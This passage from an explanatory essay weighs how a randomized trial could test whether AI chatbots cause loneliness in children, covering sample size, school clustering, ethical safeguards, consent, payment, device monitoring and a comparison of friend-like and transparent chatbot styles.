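| More time with friends, followed by less loneliness | Chatbots had been displacing friends |
| Less loneliness, but no more time with friends | Chatbots had been causing loneliness in another way, such as by raising expectations of people |
| No difference in either | Chatbot use had been a sign of loneliness, not a cause |
| More loneliness | Chatbots had been providing some comfort |

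The trial would have to be large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers would need about 15.7/*d*² children in each group. For Zhao's difference of 0.10, that is about 1,570. Adjusting for loneliness at the start could reduce this to about 1,000 if early and late scores correlate at 0.60. About 2,000 children across the two groups would then have to finish the trial, so 2,500 would have to start if a fifth dropped out. If one in five middle schoolers qualified, the researchers would have to screen 12,500, even if every eligible family agreed to take part.

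Friendships also complicate the trial, because a boy who gives up his chatbot may look for company and find that his friends are still busy with theirs. Assigning all the children in a school to the same group would deal with this, since friends would give up chatbots together. But with 50 participants per school and the intraclass correlation of 0.02 assumed earlier, the trial would need about twice as many children.

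### What researchers could ask of children

An experiment that takes chatbots away from children is easier to defend than one that gives them chatbot friends, since many parents already take them away. It still carries a risk for a child who confides in nobody else. Researchers would have to check for suicidal thoughts, give each child an adult to contact, and restore access to anyone who got worse. They would probably also exclude the most distressed children, which would make the results least informative about the children parents worry about most.

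Parents would need to give permission and would learn what their child uses the chatbot for, so children who keep their use secret would mostly stay out of the trial. Payment could also cause problems. Zhao's participants received $80 for going two weeks without AI, and almost a fifth of those who finished still broke the rule. A twelve-year-old offered that much might feel unable to refuse, and would have good reason to hide using AI on a friend's phone.

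Researchers could check for lapses by monitoring devices, but they would have to decide whether to read what children typed. Reading it could reveal that a child was in danger, but it would also intrude on conversations the child thought were private and might change what she was willing to type.

A gentler trial could let every child keep a chatbot and randomly assign one of the two styles that Kim and colleagues compared, friend-like or transparent. If the friend-like style draws children away from other people, children given the transparent one should gradually spend more time with their friends. A chatbot company would have to cooperate, and children who disliked the transparent version could switch to a competitor's product. The trial also couldn't detect any displacement that both styles cause equally, such as homework questions that children no longer ask each other.
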